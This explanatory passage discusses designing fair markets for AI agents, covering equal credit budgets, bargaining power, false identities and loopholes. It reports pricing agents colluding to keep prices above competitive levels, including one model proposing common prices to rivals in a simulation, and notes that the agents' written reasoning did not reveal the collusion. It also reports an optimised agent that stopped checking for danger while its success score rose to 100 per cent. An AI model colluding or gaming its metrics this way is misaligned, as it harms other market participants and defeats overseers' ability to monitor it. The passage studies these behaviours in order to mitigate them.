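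To make such a market fair, they suggest giving every user the same number of credits to bid for shared resources such as computing power. Their test of fairness, borrowed from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that no user should prefer another's purchases and leftover credits to their own.

Suppose two users have 100 credits each, and their agents bid for time on a shared computer. Ana values the night slot at 90 credits and the day slot at 30, while Ben values them at 80 and 60. Ana's agent buys the night slot for 70, and Ben's buys the day slot for 40. Each user's slot and leftover credits are together worth 120 to them. Ana would value Ben's slot and leftover credits at 90, and Ben would value Ana's at 110, so neither wants to swap.

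**Unequal bargaining power.** If Ben's agent is a poor negotiator and pays 75 for the day slot, he ends up with 85 and would rather have what Ana has. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets don't make agents equally skilled, and cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. An auction in which honest bidding is best would reduce the advantage of a clever strategy, but an agent would still need information about what its owner wants. People without agents would need some other way to take part.

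Agents may collude, cooperating with each other against everyone else. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues, who tested whether pricing agents would collude without being told to. Their GPT-4 agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, according to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026). *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) cites a February 2026 report by the testing company Andon Labs that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in a business simulation.

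Most of this evidence comes from simulated markets, and the behaviour may be easy to change. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports experiments in which prices responded to a plain instruction to avoid collusion. But the owners would have to give that instruction, and they profit from high prices. A coordinator would need to make collusion costly for them, for instance by fining them when it finds evidence of it. According to the survey, the coordinator can't find that evidence by reading the agents' written reasoning alone, because even the model whose reasoning most faithfully reflected its behaviour kept prices above the competitive level.

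Incentives can fail when a user can cheaply open many accounts under false identities. If every new account receives 100 credits and costs 1 to open, a user with 50 accounts gains 4,950 credits. False identities also weaken the threat of exclusion, since a member that cheats can return under another name. If cheating brings in 500, deterring it requires that the member lose more than 500 in fees, deposits or reputation by opening a new account. Tomašev and colleagues propose digital certificates of an agent's past conduct, along with proof that each account receiving free credits belongs to a different person. This proof, which could come from other verified people or an iris scan, would stop one person from claiming credits repeatedly, but an agent's owner could still pay other people to lend their identities.

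**Exploiting rules too quickly.** Agents can find weaknesses in a rule through repeated trial and error. Malenfant used a program that rewrites an agent's instructions to raise its score. With one model, Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22 to 100 per cent, but the model almost stopped checking its partner's case for danger. The dangerous option had always looked the most valuable, so the agents could avoid it without checking. When Malenfant made the least valuable option dangerous instead, success fell to zero. The score had stopped showing whether the agents were checking, without anyone falsifying a measure as the paper mills in Maine allegedly did.

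In a market, an agent can repeat a profitable trick thousands of times before anyone notices. If a loophole is worth 10 cents per trade and an agent makes 1,000 trades an hour, it earns $72,000 in 30 days. Revising the rules every hour would give the agent less time to exploit the loophole, but the tax simulation suggests that members need time to adapt before a coordinator can judge a rule. A limit of 1,000 trades a day would cap the gain at $3,000 over the same 30 days without changing the rule. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, so that a sudden crash among agents would do less damage to everyone else.
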